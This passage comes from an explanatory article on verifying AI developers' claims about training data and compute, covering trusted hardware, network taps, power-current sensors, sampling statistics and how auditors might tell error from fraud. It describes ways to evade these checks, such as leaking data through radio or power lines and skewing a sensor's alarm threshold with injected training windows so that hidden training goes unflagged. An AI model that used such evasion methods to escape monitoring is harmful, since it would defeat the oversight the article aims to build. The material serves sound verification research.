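All of this depends on the hardware's manufacturer. In the prototype, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud service. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could produce a valid statement about a comparison that never took place. Researchers have also broken into protected environments through side channels and by giving processors false information about where data sits in memory. The signed measurements let the parties reject software with known flaws, but not software whose flaws nobody has reported.

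The parties could run the same comparison on hardware from several makers. An attacker would then have to break all of the machines to produce a false result, but only one to leak the lists, since each machine holds both. Schnabl and colleagues leave this trade-off to the parties. The approach suits a check where a wrong answer would do more harm than a leak, but it is a poor way to protect a hidden test set.

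Two companies in one country may well trust a large chip maker, but rival governments probably won't. In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that such governments should not rely on any chip that both have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

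### Evidence from outside the developer's software

The comparison cannot detect an item missing from both lists, but the people who added the item usually know about it. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as verification methods because they are simple and need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

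The machines also leave evidence. Cankaya proposes recording the traffic of AI servers with network taps, devices that copy what passes through a cable:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in each cable into and out of a group of servers. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it, signs the hashes and sends them out.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the auditor's device is sending nothing else.
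3. The developer keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which file or answer.
4. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the traffic behind them.
5. The developer enters that traffic into a closed environment in its own data centre. There, three small clusters, trusted by the developer, the auditor and a third party respectively, check it against the hashes and rerun the declared work. A result leaves only if all three agree.

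If the developer loads d8 onto its training servers through a tapped cable, the tap hashes it whether or not it is in the inventory. The developer could describe the traffic as a software update, but opening those packets would show that the description was false. If the developer deletes the traffic, it can't produce the matching data when the auditor chooses those hashes.

The tap can't record data that reached the servers before anyone installed it. The auditor could therefore have the servers fill all their memory with random data and then test them on random parts of it. A server that answers correctly and fast enough has no room left for an old dataset. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in disks.

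The position of the taps also limits what they can show. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps for the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Taps there can stop the results of hidden work from getting out, but they don't directly prevent the work itself. Monitoring training more closely requires tapping the network between the chips, where traffic is far heavier. The developer might also avoid the tapped cables by sending data through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be held below a few thousand bits a second, but not stopped completely. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 16-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 35 years, while a page of text would take less than half a minute.

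The design combines existing products with parts that nobody has built:

| Part | What exists | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices; one stock exchange operator uses 60 to record its traffic | A version that can withstand attacks by a hostile state |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A prototype on a reprogrammable switch | A version built into fixed hardware |
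| Closed environment | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | The three-cluster version for AI |
| Exact replay of a model's answers | A demonstration on a model with four billion weights | A faster version |
| Memory checks | Early experiments | Telling one server's memory from another's over the network |

Even if every part worked, the developer would have to let the auditor's equipment into its data centre, with guards and inspections to prevent tampering. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for criticism and does not settle how to install and power the devices securely. The design seems excessive for a routine audit under state law but may be more realistic for a treaty.

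### Whether declared work explains the chips' use

In compute accounting, an auditor looks for missing entries by verifying the work that the developer declares, adding up the computation it required, and subtracting the total from what the chips could have done. If too little remains for a forbidden training run, the developer can't have carried one out on those chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative claim, such as that a developer has trained no model above a certain size. The accounts must also cover idle chips.

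The number of operations a developer declares won't exactly match the number its chips performed. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work would then look unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. Predicting how efficiently a given job should run is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

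The auditor also needs to know how much work the chips did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters inside each chip to count clock cycles or other signs of activity. These would require new chips, whereas sensors outside the chip could work with existing ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a sensor by clamping a probe to a graphics processor's power supply and recording 23.4 hours of current. The declared activity was answering prompts or sitting idle. A program learned the pattern of current during this activity, without any examples of training, and flagged current that differed from it. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training. When training alternated with declared activity, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay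 of three seconds.

The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have over 1,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and nobody tried to design training to fool the program.

The sensor can also be given false inputs, because the auditor records the examples of declared work on the developer's hardware. The alarm threshold was set so that 5% of the windows in a set of 340 would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to that set raised the threshold so much that the program missed all the hidden training in one test, while raising no alarms on declared work. The auditor could look for this by running some training openly and checking that the alarm goes off, but in this case the program still flagged over 99% of ordinary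 training and missed only the disguised kind.

Honest omissions can also cause the sensor to miss episodes. When the program learned from only one kind of declared work, but the threshold set also included idle time, it missed all 188 episodes. The program also flagged only 0.17% of open training, which exposed the mistake.

Even perfect compute accounting would not find d8. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 70 billion weights on an extra million tokens (about ten books) takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need less than 20 minutes. The current sensor wouldn't help either if the developer had declared the training run and hidden only some of its data. Compute accounting is useful for finding an undeclared model, but finding an undeclared document requires evidence about the data itself,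 so Cankaya wants taps to capture every piece of work, not just totals.

### How many samples to open

Nobody can open all the traffic of a data centre, so the auditor relies on random samples. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. One random record is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k independently chosen records are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

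P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Solving for k gives k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f). For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f samples.

| False records | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| One in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so three thousand samples will probably reveal a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, whether it has a million records or a trillion. But sampling is almost useless for finding a single bad record, because the auditor would have to open 950 million records out of a billion to have a 95% chance of finding it.

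A small percentage of answers can also be a large number. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 graphics processors that answers 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 processors for zero-knowledge proofs. Those processors could prove about 11,000 answers a day for a model with 13 billion weights. A day without failures would show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of answers broke the rules, which could still be nearly five million answers.

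The formula depends on three conditions:

- The developer must commit to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will choose.
- The check must recognise a false record when the auditor opens it. If it recognises only half of them, the auditor needs about twice as many samples.
- The false record must be among those the auditor samples from.

An inventory that omits d8 fails the last condition. The auditor could open every entry and find nothing wrong, because none of the entries are false. Sampling the hashes from a network tap can reveal the omission, because the tap recorded d8 without the developer's help.

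Auditors can save money by running the most expensive check on only a sample of developers. Duddu and colleagues first test every developer with a program that guesses the make-up of the training data from the model's weights. They then repeat the check with cryptography for a random sample of those that passed. If 100 developers pass, five of them wrongly, and the auditor rechecks 20, it will catch one on average and miss four. The risk of a recheck might still deter some developers from cheating.

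Deterrence depends on both the penalty and the chance of detection. A covert party will cheat if it expects to gain more than the probability of detection times the penalty. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine therefore deters only cheating worth less than $100,000. Repeated audits make detection more likely. A developer with a 10% chance of being caught in each audit has a 90% chance of being caught at least once in 22 audits.

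### Error or deceit

Auditors can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it. Cosmic rays can flip a bit in memory, a disk can lose a file, and the checking software may have bugs. According to Cankaya, audits stop deterring violations if developers can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if auditors treat every malfunction as a violation.

In Cankaya's design, a developer that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails outright. If rerunning the work gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three clusters produce different results, no result leaves the environment, and the parties investigate the clusters.

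Under the strict rule for missing traffic, no one has to argue about motives. The developer knows in advance that it must keep the data, and it can make backups. Baker and colleagues mention a similar principle from nuclear inspections, where inspectors may presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide. The agreement can also make refusing to cooperate a violation.

If a failed check succeeds when repeated, the fault was probably in the checking equipment. If it fails again, the developer's record may be wrong, but a software bug or a faulty chip in the checking equipment could also have caused both failures. Running the check on different hardware and software would help rule this out. Even a record that is clearly wrong may be wrong by accident. Arc identifies the party whose data doesn't fit the commitment, but it doesn't show whether a bank, for example, restored the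 wrong backup or deliberately swapped its dataset.

If the parties have measured how often honest checks fail, the auditor can estimate whether an audit has produced more failures than chance would explain. At a rate of one in 1,000, an audit of 3,000 records should produce about three failures, and 12 or more would occur by chance in only about one audit in 14,000. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a single faulty chip could cause all 12, so the auditor should also look at where the failures occur. Twelve failures on one chip suggest a hardware fault. They are much harder to explain innocently if they are spread across many machines but all involve the same dataset.

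Any tolerance for errors also makes it easier for the developer to cheat. If one record in 1,000 fails through honest error and the auditor accepts up to six failures in 3,000, an honest developer will fail about 3% of audits. A developer that also falsifies one record in 1,000 will pass about 60% of audits. When violations are rarer, honest failures far outnumber them. An auditor that opens three million records to look for one false record in a million can expect about three violations and 3,000 honest failures.

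An auditor could also abuse the tolerance by rigging its device in the closed environment to give a wrong answer. The clusters' outputs would then differ, and no result would leave the environment. If the device did this only when a secret bit was 1, for example, the missing result would reveal that bit to the auditor. Cankaya therefore suggests a limit on such faults, after which the parties investigate the device.

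The developer and auditor should agree on how to investigate a mismatch before the first one occurs. They could begin by repeating the check, then open more records from the same machine or dataset, and finally show the disputed record to a reviewer bound to secrecy. Each step reveals more of the developer's data, so a developer with an innocent explanation has to give up some privacy to prove it.

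Neither party is well placed to make the final decision on whether a mismatch is an error or fraud. The developer has a reason to call it an error, and an auditor working for a competitor or a rival state may have a reason to call it fraud. The third cluster in Cankaya's design can show what the record contains, but not why it is wrong. Within one country, a regulator or court can question staff and demand internal messages, which are often better evidence of intent than any hash. Rival states share no such court, and Cankaya leaves what an investigation should involve partly to politics.
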